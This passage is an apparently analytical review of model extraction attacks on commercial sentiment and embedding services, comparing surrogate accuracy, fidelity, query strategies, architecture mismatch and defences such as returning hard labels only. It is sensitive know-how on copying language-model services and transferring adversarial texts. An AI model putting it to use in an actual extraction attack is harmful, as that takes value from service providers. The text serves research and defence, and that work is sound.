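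Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to domain adaptation, meaning that the surrogate adjusts to a kind of text that the victim was not trained for. They support this with a theoretical upper limit on the surrogate's error on the new texts. The limit is the sum of the victim's error on its own kind of text, twice the statistical distance between the two kinds of text, and the disagreement between surrogate and victim. This does not explain how a surrogate could outperform its victim, because the limit is lowest when the two never disagree, and the surrogate then makes all of the victim's mistakes. The noise experiment is better evidence for domain adaptation than this limit.

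Whatever produced IBM's large gain, the surrogate's fidelity on the financial texts was at most 74%. If the surrogate and the service never made a mistake on the same text, they agreed on just 44%. The accuracies on film reviews allow much higher fidelity, but either live surrogate could still have fallen well short of the limits in the table.

### Whether the companies' answers were worth having

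The simulated victims can also serve as a control. Xu and colleagues made them from public language models and public film reviews, so an attacker could build a similar model without querying a company, use it to label the new texts, and train a surrogate on those labels. On film-review sentences, surrogates trained this way were 90.13% and 90.72% accurate, better than either live service's surrogate. On financial texts, the surrogate made using BERT was slightly less accurate than those trained on Google's or IBM's labels, while the one made using RoBERTa was nearly four points more accurate than the better of those two.

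Google's and IBM's answers gave the attacker little that public data could not. This weakens the claim that such an attack takes something valuable from the company, at least for these two kinds of text. A company would have more to lose if its classifier were much better than a fine-tuned public model, but neither Google's nor IBM's was here.

Human labels cost more than queries to a commercial service, but on financial texts they produced a much more accurate classifier. Xu and colleagues put the price of labelling at five cents a text, or $480.65 for the whole film-review collection and $98.40 for the financial one. On film reviews, a BERT classifier trained on human labels was 91.49% accurate, only two or three points better than the surrogates of the live services, so saving more than $470 by copying a service could be attractive. On financial texts, the human-labelled classifier was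 97.72% accurate. For less than $100 in labelling, a competitor could have built a classifier that made about one mistake in 44 texts, while the surrogates of Google and IBM made about one in six or seven.

### Learning from two services at once

Xu and colleagues also trained surrogates on the answers of two victims together. Each text appeared twice in the training data, once with Google's answer and once with IBM's. This has the same effect on the loss as averaging the two answers. If pₖ and qₖ are the scores that Google and IBM give to class k, and sₖ is the surrogate's score, then

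½(−Σₖ pₖ log sₖ) + ½(−Σₖ qₖ log sₖ) = −Σₖ ½(pₖ + qₖ) log sₖ

The right-hand side is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the average of the two services' scores as the target. The researchers tried both versions on Google and IBM. Accuracy on film reviews was 89.75% with duplicated texts and 89.76% with averaged scores. On financial texts, the two versions were a point apart, which is within the variation between runs.

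Averaging the services' scores helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose IBM scores a favourable sentence 0.90 positive and Google scores it only 0.40. The average is 0.65, so the surrogate learns the right label. This works because Google's wrong score is closer to 0.5 than IBM's correct one. If both services are wrong, the average is wrong too.

On financial texts, the combined surrogate was 89.82% accurate, nearly five points better than the surrogate of IBM alone and six better than the surrogate of Google alone. This suggests that many of the two services' mistakes were on different texts. On film reviews, the improvement over the surrogate of IBM alone was 0.58 points, no larger than the standard deviation between runs. The pattern was the same for the two simulated victims, whose combined surrogate was 90.53% accurate on financial texts and 91.57% accurate on film reviews. On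 film reviews, it matched the classifier trained on human labels.

To test whether using more victims helps, the researchers split the IMDB reviews into four parts and trained a separate BERT victim on each. These victims were between 84.5% and 86.6% accurate on film-review sentences, and their individual surrogates between 86.2% and 87.7%. A surrogate that learned from two of the victims reached 88.30%, and one that learned from all four reached 89.18%. The surrogate of a single victim trained on all the reviews reached 88.58%, so four victims trained on separate parts of the data were at least as useful for training a surrogate as one victim trained on all of it.

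Copying several services at once can also work less well than copying one. Xu and colleagues tried this with commercial translation services, using legal texts, on which Bing was clearly better than Google. A copy trained on both services scored 34.94 on a standard scale of translation quality, compared with 35.45 for a copy trained on Bing alone. The translation attacks were much less profitable in general. The copies beat the live systems by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, and translating the legal texts alone cost an estimated $3,396 at Bing's prices and $6,822 at Google's.

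A combined surrogate threatens the services' market more than it threatens any one company's secrets. Because it copies more than one service, its fidelity to Google and its fidelity to IBM are measured separately, and training makes it less faithful to each where their outputs differ. This doesn't hurt a competitor who wants an accurate product, but someone who wants to imitate or probe a particular service would do better to query that service alone.

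### Fidelity to Amazon and Microsoft

Liang and colleagues measured fidelity directly on different companies' services. They built MeBench, an open-source test platform with four kinds of attack, 11 surrogate architectures and six datasets. Four of the datasets contain photographs of faces, which the services classify by emotion. The other two contain IMDB film reviews and Yelp reviews. The researchers queried Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services in 2023.

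In the basic attack, a random fifth of each collection was set aside for testing, and queries were drawn from the rest. The services returned a confidence score for every class, and the surrogate learned from all of these scores. For the sentiment attacks, the surrogates started from RoBERTa or XLNet, both public pretrained language models.

Fidelity, the share of reviews on which a surrogate gave the same label as the service it copied, was 84.30% on IMDB film reviews and 90.88% on Yelp reviews for Amazon's service, and 86.35% and 92.18% for Microsoft's. It was lower in all four cases when the test reviews came from the collection that the attacker had not used for queries.

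These results show that an attacker can get a fairly good copy of a live sentiment service without knowing how the company built it, but they are worse than the best simulated results. Krishna and colleagues' surrogate agreed with its victim on 94.9% of short film-review sentences. Dai and colleagues reached 84.7% on IMDB, about the same as the live attack on Amazon, with only 320 randomly chosen training reviews and hard labels. Liang and colleagues' attacker had soft labels and, if the study used all 50,000 reviews in the standard IMDB collection, about 40,000 queries.

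Part of the difference may come from the number of classes. The simulated victims had two, while Amazon's service had four and Microsoft's three. A surrogate of Amazon's service has to learn, for instance, how the service distinguishes "mixed" from "negative", and there is no reason to expect a pretrained model to distinguish them the same way. Liang and colleagues suggest that fidelity for Amazon was higher on Yelp because Yelp reviews include more mixed opinions, which gave the surrogate more examples of that class. That can't be the whole explanation, since fidelity for Microsoft, which has one class fewer, improved nearly as much. Yelp reviews are also shorter, averaging 140 words compared with 234 for IMDB, and a short review has less room for conflicting remarks.

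It is hard to tell how much of the agreement is due to copying. If a service labels most Yelp reviews positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" will agree with it most of the time. The study did not include a control surrogate trained on human labels alone, so there is no baseline to subtract. The simulated attacks had the same problem, but their published accuracies at least allow an estimate of chance agreement.

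The attacker's choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, also affected fidelity. Liang and colleagues compared four. A RoBERTa surrogate of Amazon's service had a fidelity of 42.9% with the oldest optimizer, about 75% with two standard ones and 81.2% with Lion, a recent one. For an XLNet surrogate of Microsoft's service, all four gave between 84% and 87%. One low-fidelity copy is therefore weak evidence that a service is hard to copy. An attacker can train several surrogates on the same stored answers, without paying the company more, and keep the one that best matches answers held back for testing.

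Results also varied between companies on the same data. On one collection of face photographs, fidelity was about 64% for Amazon and 84% for Microsoft. Amazon used eight emotion classes and Microsoft seven, and the companies presumably differed in training data and in how they processed images and scores. Results from one service therefore poorly predict results from another, even for the same task.

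Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Practical and Efficient Model Extraction of Sentiment Analysis APIs*, attacked two more commercial sentiment services, as well as two victim models on three datasets. Their framework, PEEP, is meant for an attacker who can only send queries. It uses a new query strategy to turn public texts from outside the victim's domain into substitute training data, and chooses the surrogate's architecture with a greedy search. The researchers report that PEEP was consistently more effective and efficient than the best earlier methods. This adds to the evidence that live sentiment services can be copied, but outperforming earlier methods doesn't establish how good the copies were.

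### Laboratory conclusions that weakened on live services

Liang and colleagues also checked six conclusions from earlier research, most of it on simulated victims. They classed their result on adversarial queries as inconsistent with the earlier work and the other five as partially inconsistent.

| Earlier conclusion | Result on live services | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Using the victim's architecture for the surrogate helps greatly | The surrogate's architecture has a limited effect | Faces and sentiment |
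| More complex surrogates are better | The effect depends on the task, and pretraining matters more | Faces and sentiment |
| Semi-supervised learning saves many queries | It saves fewer than in local experiments and lowers adversarial fidelity | Faces only |
| Active learning saves many queries | It helps only slightly and is sometimes harmful | Faces only |
| Adversarial queries make the attack cheaper and more faithful | They have little effect on fidelity or reduce it, but may raise adversarial fidelity | Faces only |
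| Altering the confidence scores is an effective defence | Rounding the scores weakens the attack but does not prevent it | Faces only |

Four of the six revisions rest entirely on services that classify facial expressions (see the last column). These four revisions show that a laboratory result may fail on a live service, but they don't show that these particular results fail on a sentiment service.

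The clearest case is semi-supervised learning, where the attacker trains on unlabelled examples as well as those the victim has labelled. Liang and colleagues tested a method called MixMatch, in which the surrogate predicts labels for the unlabelled images and is then trained on blends of labelled and unlabelled ones. They first tried it on their own victim model, which classified small photographs of objects, and it raised fidelity by 7 to 30 points with budgets of 256 to 4,096 queries. On Microsoft's face service, the average improvement was 1.1 points for one image collection and 1.4 for another. On Amazon's, it was 5.9 points.

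Active learning had similar results. The version in this study uses the current surrogate to pick images that represent the whole pool. It added between 3 and 10 points against the researchers' own victim model. Against Microsoft and Amazon, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.8, and with one collection it was worse than random choice at every budget. Liang and colleagues suspect that the early surrogate is too crude to select images well, and that by the time it improves, the attacker has used up the queries.

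Adversarial queries are images that the attacker has altered to confuse the current surrogate, in the hope that the victim's answers will reveal where the surrogate's boundaries are wrong. On one image collection, these queries raised fidelity to Amazon's service by an average of 5.6 points but lowered fidelity to the service of Face++, a Chinese company, from 67.8% to 47.5% at the largest budget tested. Because their effect is so unpredictable, they are of little use to an attacker who has to pay for each attempt.

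The local victim classified objects, while the live ones classified emotions, and the images came from different collections. The results therefore don't show that live services are inherently resistant to these techniques. A fairer comparison would include a local victim trained to recognize emotions and queried with the same face photographs as the live services. Xu and colleagues' experiments are more informative here because they used the same texts for simulated and live victims.

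For text classifiers, by contrast, the limited live evidence suggests that active learning helps. In the 2018 attack on DatumBox, choosing uncertain tweets cut disagreement from 31% to 19%. That method selects texts near the surrogate's decision boundary, while the one used on the face services selects representative examples. Dai and colleagues' selection of Wikipedia sentences, which helped a lot on simulated sentiment victims, is closer to the second method. Whether their selection would also help against Google or Amazon is unknown, and Liang and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that it would.

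### Copies of commercial embedding services

The most recent sentiment answers in these studies are from 2023. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* describes newer experiments on models that generate text as hard to compare because they differ so much in access, query budgets and goals. There is newer live evidence from another text task in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, where Tamber, Xian and Lin (2025) copied embedding models sold by OpenAI and Cohere.

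An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Search engines use this to find passages that match a query. OpenAI's model returned 3,072 numbers per text and Cohere's 1,024. The attacker trains a surrogate to produce a vector pointing in the same direction as the service's. If tᵢ is the service's vector for text i and sᵢ is the surrogate's, the loss is

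L = −(1/n) Σᵢ (tᵢ · sᵢ) / (‖tᵢ‖ ‖sᵢ‖)

which reaches its minimum of −1 when all the directions match.

Tamber and colleagues started from BERT and trained surrogates on up to 8.7 million pairs of texts and vectors. The texts were search queries and web passages from MS MARCO, a public collection. The researchers put the cost of the vectors at $88 for OpenAI and $68 for Cohere. Renting a processor to train the larger surrogate cost about $198, so either copy cost less than $300.

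They then tested how well the surrogates found relevant passages, on MS MARCO and on 17 other collections covering subjects such as medicine, finance and news. The scores below are for the larger surrogate. They are out of 100, and are higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. In the last column, the surrogate converted only the queries into vectors, which were then compared with passage vectors from the service.

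| Service and test collections | Service alone | Surrogate alone | Surrogate's queries, service's passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, MS MARCO | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| Cohere, other collections | 52.8 | 47.1 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI, MS MARCO | 71.7 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI, other collections | 52.5 | 46.7 | 47.4 |

On text like that used for training, the surrogate for Cohere's service was as good as the service itself, and the surrogate for OpenAI's was about three points behind. On other collections, both scored about six points below the services they copied. Unlike Xu and colleagues' surrogates, neither beat the service it copied by a wide margin on any text, as one would expect when the services are strong.

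The last column comes closer to measuring fidelity, because a search that mixes the surrogate's vectors with the service's works only if the two models place texts in nearly the same positions. On the unfamiliar collections, the surrogate for Cohere's service kept 98% of the service's score, and the one for OpenAI's kept 90%.

Learning from both services at once helped here too, but less than it did with financial sentiment. On six test collections, the combined surrogate averaged 57.7, compared with 56.7 for Cohere's surrogate and 55.0 for OpenAI's. The services themselves still scored higher, averaging 59.1 and 60.2.

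The success of these attacks does not directly predict how well sentiment services can be copied. An embedding service returns more than a thousand numbers per query, while a sentiment service returns a few scores at most, so an attacker learns far more from each query to an embedding service. Even so, the embedding surrogates needed a lot of data. With 100,000 training pairs, a smaller surrogate of Cohere's model scored 67.5 on MS MARCO and one of OpenAI's scored 59.4. With all 8.7 million pairs, they scored 71.4 and 68.6.

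Cohere's model was consistently easier to copy than OpenAI's. Tamber and colleagues suspect this is because it was built on BERT, like their surrogates. Cohere had published the program that splits texts into units for the model, which was of the type used with BERT. The model's input limit and vector length also fitted a large version of BERT, whereas OpenAI's did not. The researchers therefore advise companies to start from a model that outsiders can't easily guess. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing only two services, which also differed in vector length and probably in training data.

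## Unknown architecture and unknown training data

Tamber and colleagues advise building a service on a model that outsiders can't guess. This helps only if an attacker gains by starting from the same base model as the service. For classifiers, the gain depends on what the attacker wants to do with the copy. Starting from a different base model lowers the copy's accuracy only slightly, but it can make the copy much less useful for finding texts that fool the service.

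### Mismatched architectures in the laboratory

He et al. tested mismatches between victim and surrogate models on news-topic classification rather than sentiment. The victims sorted articles into four topics, and the surrogates were trained on the victims' outputs for about 112,000 other news texts. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet each come in a base version with 12 layers and a large version with 24.

| Victim | Surrogate | Surrogate's accuracy | Adversarial transfer rate |
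|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |

The accuracies differ by less than two points, while the transfer rates differ by more than 30. With 1,457 test articles, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. An attacker who chose a surrogate by its accuracy could easily pick one whose adversarial texts transfer poorly. Against the BERT-base victim, for example, BERT-large was the slightly more accurate surrogate, but its adversarial texts fooled the victim ten points less often than those made on BERT-base.

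A shared starting point explains the BERT results better than model capability does, since both matched pairs have higher transfer rates than both mismatched pairs. He and colleagues took the high rate in the first row as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the rest of the table doesn't support this. When the surrogate was BERT-base, the BERT-large victim was harder to fool than the BERT-base one.

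A mismatch also lowers accuracy somewhat on harder tasks. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on natural language inference, a BERT-large surrogate was 77.8% accurate when it copied a BERT-large victim and 76.3% when it copied a BERT-base one. For a BERT-base surrogate, the mismatch lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 72.5%. A stronger base model can more than make up for such losses. On question answering, an XLNet-large surrogate of a BERT-large victim scored 89.2, compared with 86.1 for a BERT-large surrogate. XLNet also scored 2.2 points higher when both models learned from human labels, so most of its advantage probably had nothing to do with copying. Krishna and colleagues concluded that matching architectures is "a secondary concern", which is fair for accuracy, the only measure they used in these comparisons.

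### Why ordinary texts can hide a mismatch

He and colleagues reported 94.5% accuracy for the BERT-base victim and 90.5% and 90.7% for its two surrogates, so the victim and each surrogate must have agreed on the correct label for at least 85% of the ordinary articles. Most articles are easy to classify, and any competent model gets them right. Adversarial texts are different because the attacker builds each one around a weakness of the surrogate that the victim may not share.

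A rough calculation makes the difference clearer. Call a model's score for the right label, minus its highest score for any other label, its margin. The model is right when the margin is positive. The gradient of the margin, g, gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the margin fastest, so an attacker moves the text the opposite way. For a change of size ε, the effects on surrogate and victim are approximately

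change in surrogate's margin = −ε‖gₛ‖

change in victim's margin = −ε‖gᵥ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose that both models have a margin of 2 on some article, both gradients have length 1, and the attacker makes a change of size 3. The surrogate's margin falls to −1, so it now mislabels the article. If cos θ is 0.9, the victim's margin falls to −0.7 and the attack transfers. If cos θ is 0.3, the victim's margin is still 1.1 and the attack fails. The two models agreed on the original article in both cases. Agreement on ordinary texts depends only on the signs of the margins, whereas transfer also depends on whether the gradients point the same way. Two models fine-tuned from identical parameters are likelier to have similar gradients than two that started from different ones.

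The size of the change matters too. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measured transfer between image classifiers with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Between 0% and 16% of the altered images fooled the victim. The researchers suspect that the changes were too small. This fits the calculation, because a change that barely flips the surrogate's prediction has no margin to make up for the victim's gradient pointing in a different direction.

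Text complicates this because an attacker can only swap letters or words and cannot change a sentence by an arbitrary amount. Text models can also differ in their tokenizers, which split a sentence into units such as words, parts of words or single characters before the model processes it. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) compares pairs of classifiers that differ in one respect, using news articles and film reviews. For each pair, the experimenters made 1,000 adversarial texts on one model and tried them on the other. They then corrected each pair's transfer rate by subtracting the rate between two models that differed only in their random starting parameters. For every dataset and attack, tokenization had the greatest influence on transfer, followed by architecture, the type of word representation and the size of the network.

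This may explain the lower half of the table above. Both sizes of BERT normally share a tokenizer, while RoBERTa and XLNet each have their own. He and colleagues' attack relies on typing errors, and different models may split a misspelling such as "agg" into different pieces. With the BERT-base surrogate, the transfer rate averaged 33% for RoBERTa and XLNet victims and 45% for BERT victims. Tokenization can't explain why the BERT-large surrogate did 22 points better against BERT-large than against BERT-base, so shared starting parameters probably matter as well.

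### What made a difference on live services

Nobody outside Amazon or Microsoft knows which surrogate would match their sentiment models, so Liang and colleagues could vary only the surrogate. The table shows each surrogate's fidelity to each service on IMDB film reviews.

| Surrogate | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet-base, no pretraining | 36.4% | 65.8% |
| XLNet-base, pretrained | 84.5% | 86.2% |
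| XLNet-large, pretrained | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa-base, no pretraining | 53.9% | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa-base, pretrained | 79.0% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained | 81.2% | 86.6% |

Pretraining raised fidelity by 12 to 48 points. Using the larger version of a model added about two points in one case and half a point or less in the others. Without pretraining, XLNet learned almost nothing useful about Amazon's service. The standard IMDB collection is half positive and half negative reviews, so a surrogate that gave every review the same label might have matched Amazon's answers about as often as XLNet did.

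The choice between XLNet and RoBERTa made almost no difference for Microsoft, but for Amazon the base version of XLNet was 5.5 points better. Liang and colleagues presented such results as a revision of the earlier claim that matching the victim's architecture helps greatly, but their experiment doesn't test that claim. XLNet and RoBERTa may both have been poor matches for Microsoft's model, or equally good ones, and either would produce the same small difference. An attacker can reach a fidelity of 84% to 87% on these reviews without knowing the architecture, but the results don't show how much the attacker would gain by learning it.

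Poor training can lower a surrogate's fidelity more than a poor choice of architecture. With SGD, the oldest of the four optimizers in the study, the pretrained RoBERTa surrogate of Amazon's service reached only 42.9% fidelity, worse than the RoBERTa-base surrogate with no pretraining. SGD also lowered RoBERTa's fidelity to Microsoft's service from 86.6% to 65.8%, and XLNet's fidelity to Amazon's from 84.3% to 71.7%.

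These gaps may be weak evidence about the optimizers themselves. Liang and colleagues took the settings for all four optimizers from the paper that introduced Lion, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. SGD might have done better with a different learning rate.

### Whether a search for the right architecture pays

PEEP, the method Wu and colleagues used against two commercial sentiment services, searches for a suitable architecture, which is odd if architecture has so little effect. They argue that earlier attacks on text services often assumed knowledge of the victim's architecture that real attackers lack. PEEP also changes how the attacker chooses queries, so its advantage over earlier methods doesn't show how much the architecture search contributed.

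The two positions may be compatible, because an architecture can suit the attacker's data without resembling the victim's. Oliynyk and colleagues argue for choosing a surrogate that suits the data. Their victims sorted small photographs into ten kinds of object (the CIFAR-10 task) and returned only hard labels. One victim was a ResNet-34, a network with 34 layers. With 1,000 queries, a surrogate of the same design had a fidelity of 78.7%, while the smaller ResNet-18 reached 82.5%. With 45,000 queries, both reached about 93.5%. The smaller network seems to have made better use of scarce data, and its mismatch with the victim did no visible harm. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore think the importance of the victim's architecture is overstated. They suggest judging a candidate by how well it learns the task from human labels, which an attacker on a sentiment service could do with public reviews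 before paying for any queries.

Badly chosen queries may also make architecture matter more. Dai and colleagues paired BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet as victims and surrogates on hate-speech detection, with about 950 queries. Surrogates trained on queries chosen by earlier methods did well only if their architecture matched the victim's, but those trained on Dai and colleagues' selected queries also did well when the architectures differed. Liang and colleagues' attacker drew queries from the same collection as the test reviews, while PEEP starts from public texts outside the victim's domain. Searching over architectures could therefore be worthwhile for PEEP and nearly pointless in Liang and colleagues' set-up.

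The attacker's aim may also matter here. In the hate-speech experiment, BERT surrogates had higher fidelity than RoBERTa surrogates but lower accuracy. An attacker who ranks candidates by accuracy could therefore reject the most faithful copy, and He and colleagues' results suggest that the attacker could also reject the one best suited to adversarial attacks.

A direct test would compare PEEP's chosen architecture with a standard pretrained XLNet, using the same stored answers from a live service and tuning the training of both models with equal care. The comparison would be repeated with in-domain and out-of-domain queries. If the search's advantage disappeared after tuning, the search had mainly been making up for poor training.

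### Why the query texts matter

The victim's training data raises a similar problem. In the simulated attacks, the test texts came from the same collection as the victim's training data, so queries that resembled one also resembled the other. On a live service, the texts an attacker wants to classify may differ from the training data. An attacker who wants to classify hotel reviews needs the copy to work on hotel reviews, whatever the company trained its model on. The attacker can choose queries to suit that use without knowing the company's data. Xu and colleagues' surrogates of Google's and IBM's services, trained on financial texts, did well on other financial texts, although the services themselves did poorly on them.

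When the queries don't resemble the texts on which the attacker will use the copy, fidelity falls for several reasons. The simplest is a matter of proportions. Let p(t) be the share of test texts of kind t, and f(t) the surrogate's fidelity on texts of that kind. Then

fidelity = Σₜ p(t) f(t)

Training raises f(t) mainly for the kinds of text that are common among the queries. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its victim on 95% of clear-cut reviews but on only 50% of reviews that mix praise and blame, because only 5% of the queries were mixed. Its fidelity is about 93% on a collection with the same proportions as the queries, but 81.5% on one where 30% of the reviews are mixed, although the surrogate hasn't changed.

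A victim's answers to unfamiliar texts may also depend partly on the random seed used in training. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models with different seeds. The models agreed closely on ordinary test questions, but their average overlap was only 53.0 on questions built from Wikipedia text. Many of the victim's answers to the Wikipedia questions would therefore have been different with another seed, and such answers contain little information about how the victim handles normal input. Surrogates trained only on queries that the five models answered alike were consistently better than those trained on an equal number of random queries. Krishna and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for sentiment, where the effect may be weaker because there are only two possible answers.

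Unsuitable texts can also get mostly the same answer. When Dai and colleagues sent random Wikipedia sentences to an online hate-speech detector, one answer outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1. At that ratio, an attacker with 320 queries would get about ten examples of the rarer class.

Queries on the right subject can still work poorly if they are the wrong kind of text. When Dai and colleagues sent their IMDB victim 320 of the short film-review sentences in SST-2, fidelity was 76.5%, compared with 84.7% for the same number of full-length IMDB reviews. Increasing the number of SST-2 sentences to 800 raised fidelity only to 77.4%, still below the 80.0% reached with 200 IMDB reviews.

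In one of He and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, using more queries made up for most of the difference between two sources of query text. The victim model sorted blog posts into ten topics. With about 3,500 queries, the surrogate was 84.6% accurate when the queries were Amazon reviews but only 32.9% accurate when they were news articles. With twice as many queries, the figures were 88.2% and 83.1%.

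### From Yelp to film reviews and back

Liang and colleagues tested how query texts affect surrogates of live sentiment services. They trained surrogates on each service's answers to one of two collections of reviews and measured fidelity on both.

| Service | Test reviews | Queries from the same collection | Queries from the other collection | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | IMDB | 84.3% | 68.1% | 16.2 |
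| Amazon | Yelp | 90.9% | 80.7% | 10.2 |
| Microsoft | IMDB | 86.4% | 84.6% | 1.8 |
| Microsoft | Yelp | 92.2% | 90.5% | 1.7 |

With the same two collections of reviews, the attacker's choice between them made little difference for Microsoft, but the wrong choice greatly reduced the surrogate's performance for Amazon. Liang and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's performance on new data depends far more on how that data is related to the training data than on the service. That may be true of their experiments on faces, where surrogates trained on photographs of exaggerated expressions did badly on ordinary ones, but it doesn't fit these results, where the loss varied so much between services.

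Liang and colleagues plausibly suggest that Amazon's extra "mixed" label made surrogates of its service less general than surrogates of Microsoft's. The difference between positive and negative reviews is fairly clear in any collection, so a pretrained model can learn it from either Yelp or film reviews. But how much criticism makes a positive review mixed is a matter of convention, and a surrogate can learn Amazon's convention only from examples. A surrogate trained on short Yelp reviews may therefore set the threshold in the wrong place for longer film reviews.

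The surrogate trained on Yelp lost more than the one trained on IMDB, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Liang and colleagues describe IMDB reviews as highly polarized and Yelp reviews as more varied. A surrogate trained on IMDB should thus see too few mixed reviews and do badly on Yelp, while one trained on Yelp should be well prepared for IMDB. The Yelp surrogate may have learned to use the "mixed" label too freely, or the length of the film reviews may have caused trouble unrelated to that label.

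Amazon's and Microsoft's services also differ in more than their number of classes, so two services are too few to confirm the explanation. A count of the disagreements by label would help. The explanation would be convincing if most of them involved "mixed" and Amazon's losses shrank to Microsoft's level without those reviews.

An attacker can easily miss such losses. The natural check is to hold back some of the queries and their answers and test the copy on them, but Oliynyk and colleagues found that this can underestimate or overestimate fidelity. They copied one of their CIFAR-10 victims with 45,000 images from each of two other sources. With a more difficult collection that had the same ten classes, fidelity was 77.9% on the held-back images and 89.6% on the victim's own test set, an underestimate of about 12 points. With images made by a generator, which were too easy, fidelity was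 92.9% on the held-back images and 77.3% on the test set, an overestimate of about 16 points.

Liang and colleagues' figures for Microsoft show the same pattern on a smaller scale, but IMDB was the more difficult collection. An attacker who tested on held-back IMDB reviews would have underestimated fidelity on Yelp by four points, and one who tested on held-back Yelp reviews would have overestimated fidelity on IMDB by nearly eight. For Amazon, both checks overestimated fidelity on the other collection. The surrogate trained on Yelp agreed with the service on 90.9% of the held-back Yelp reviews, about 23 points more than on film reviews. The attacker would have had to send Amazon some film reviews to discover this gap. A few hundred would have cost less than a dollar at a rate like Google's dollar per thousand texts.

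## Output formats, query limits and service updates

An attacker who has a suitable architecture and suitable texts still depends on things that only the company behind a live service controls. The service has to return answers in a usable form, allow enough queries, and keep the same model while the attacker collects the answers. Output formats and query limits are small obstacles on the services whose details are public. Updates rarely interfere with the copying itself, but they can make an old copy a poor match for the current service.

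### From a signed score to a label

Amazon's service returns a label and scores for four classes. This output is the easiest for an attacker to use because simulated victims return answers in the same form, so the attacker can put Amazon's scores directly into the loss function. Microsoft's service returned scores for three classes when Liang and colleagues queried it in 2023. IBM's service also returned continuous scores, which Xu and colleagues used as soft labels.

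Google returns a single score between −1 and 1. An attacker who wants two classes can convert a score s into a probability of (1 + s)/2 that the text is positive, so 0.2 becomes 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. The attacker can also train the surrogate to predict the score itself and decide on classes later. Neither method separates neutral texts from mixed ones. To reproduce that distinction, the surrogate must also learn to predict Google's separate magnitude value.

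Measuring accuracy or fidelity in classes also requires deciding how wide the neutral band should be. Suppose that scores above t count as positive, scores below −t as negative and everything in between as neutral. Here are ten invented reviews, with the scores of a service and its surrogate.

| Review | Human label | Service's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.8 | 0.7 |
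| 2 | Positive | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Positive | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Positive | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | Positive | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | Negative | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 7 | Negative | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 8 | Negative | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 9 | Negative | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 10 | Negative | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The next table shows the same scores under four values of t. The middle two values are the cut-offs in Google Cloud's example.

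| Neutral band | Service's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (t = 0) | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| −0.15 to 0.15 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| −0.65 to 0.65 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The two models' scores differ by at most 0.2, so their labels differ only when a cut-off falls between the two scores. Cut-offs at −0.25 and 0.25 separate the scores on four of the ten reviews. With the widest band, both models label eight reviews neutral and fidelity is perfect, although the service labels only two correctly.

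Some evaluators leave neutral answers out instead of counting them as errors. With t at 0.25, the service is right on all six reviews it calls positive or negative, so its accuracy would be 100% if neutral answers were left out and 60% if they counted as errors. The treatment of neutral answers may partly explain the low accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured for IBM's service on financial texts. For a service with a signed score, the average difference between the two models' scores is a safer measure of similarity. Here it is 0.12, whatever the cut-off.

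### What an attacker loses without the scores

A company could make copying harder by returning only the label. He et al. and Xu et al. both tested this on simulated victims. The table gives accuracy, and the last column shows how many points the attacker loses.

| Study | Test texts and victim | Victim | Surrogate, soft labels | Surrogate, hard labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Trustpilot, BERT | 85.5% | 85.3% | 84.6% | 0.7 |
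| He and colleagues | Yelp, BERT | 95.6% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 0.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Film reviews, BERT | 87.92% | 90.44% | 88.58% | 1.86 |
| Xu and colleagues | Film reviews, RoBERTa | 89.40% | 90.12% | 90.12% | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Financial texts, BERT | 74.94% | 82.03% | 80.25% | 1.78 |
| Xu and colleagues | Financial texts, RoBERTa | 80.00% | 87.85% | 85.57% | 2.28 |

On sentiment tasks, returning only hard labels lowered the surrogates' performance by at most 2.3 points. The losses on Trustpilot and Yelp are smaller than the sampling error of those test sets, and all four of Xu et al.'s surrogates still outperformed their victims. He et al. found a larger loss, from 88.2% to 85.6%, on blog posts with ten possible topics. This makes sense because with ten classes a soft label also shows which other topics came close. With two classes, the second score follows from the first, and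 on an easy text both are near 1 or 0, so the soft label adds little.

These experiments probably understate the value of scores in some situations. Both studies gave the attacker the full query budget, and scores may help more when the attacker gets few answers. Both also measured accuracy, but a surrogate trained on hard labels could resemble the victim less, particularly in its confidence, without being much less accurate.

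Xu and colleagues recommend that companies return only labels, which would at least reduce the copier's advantage. But customers who now decide for themselves what counts as clearly positive on Google's scale couldn't do so with labels alone.

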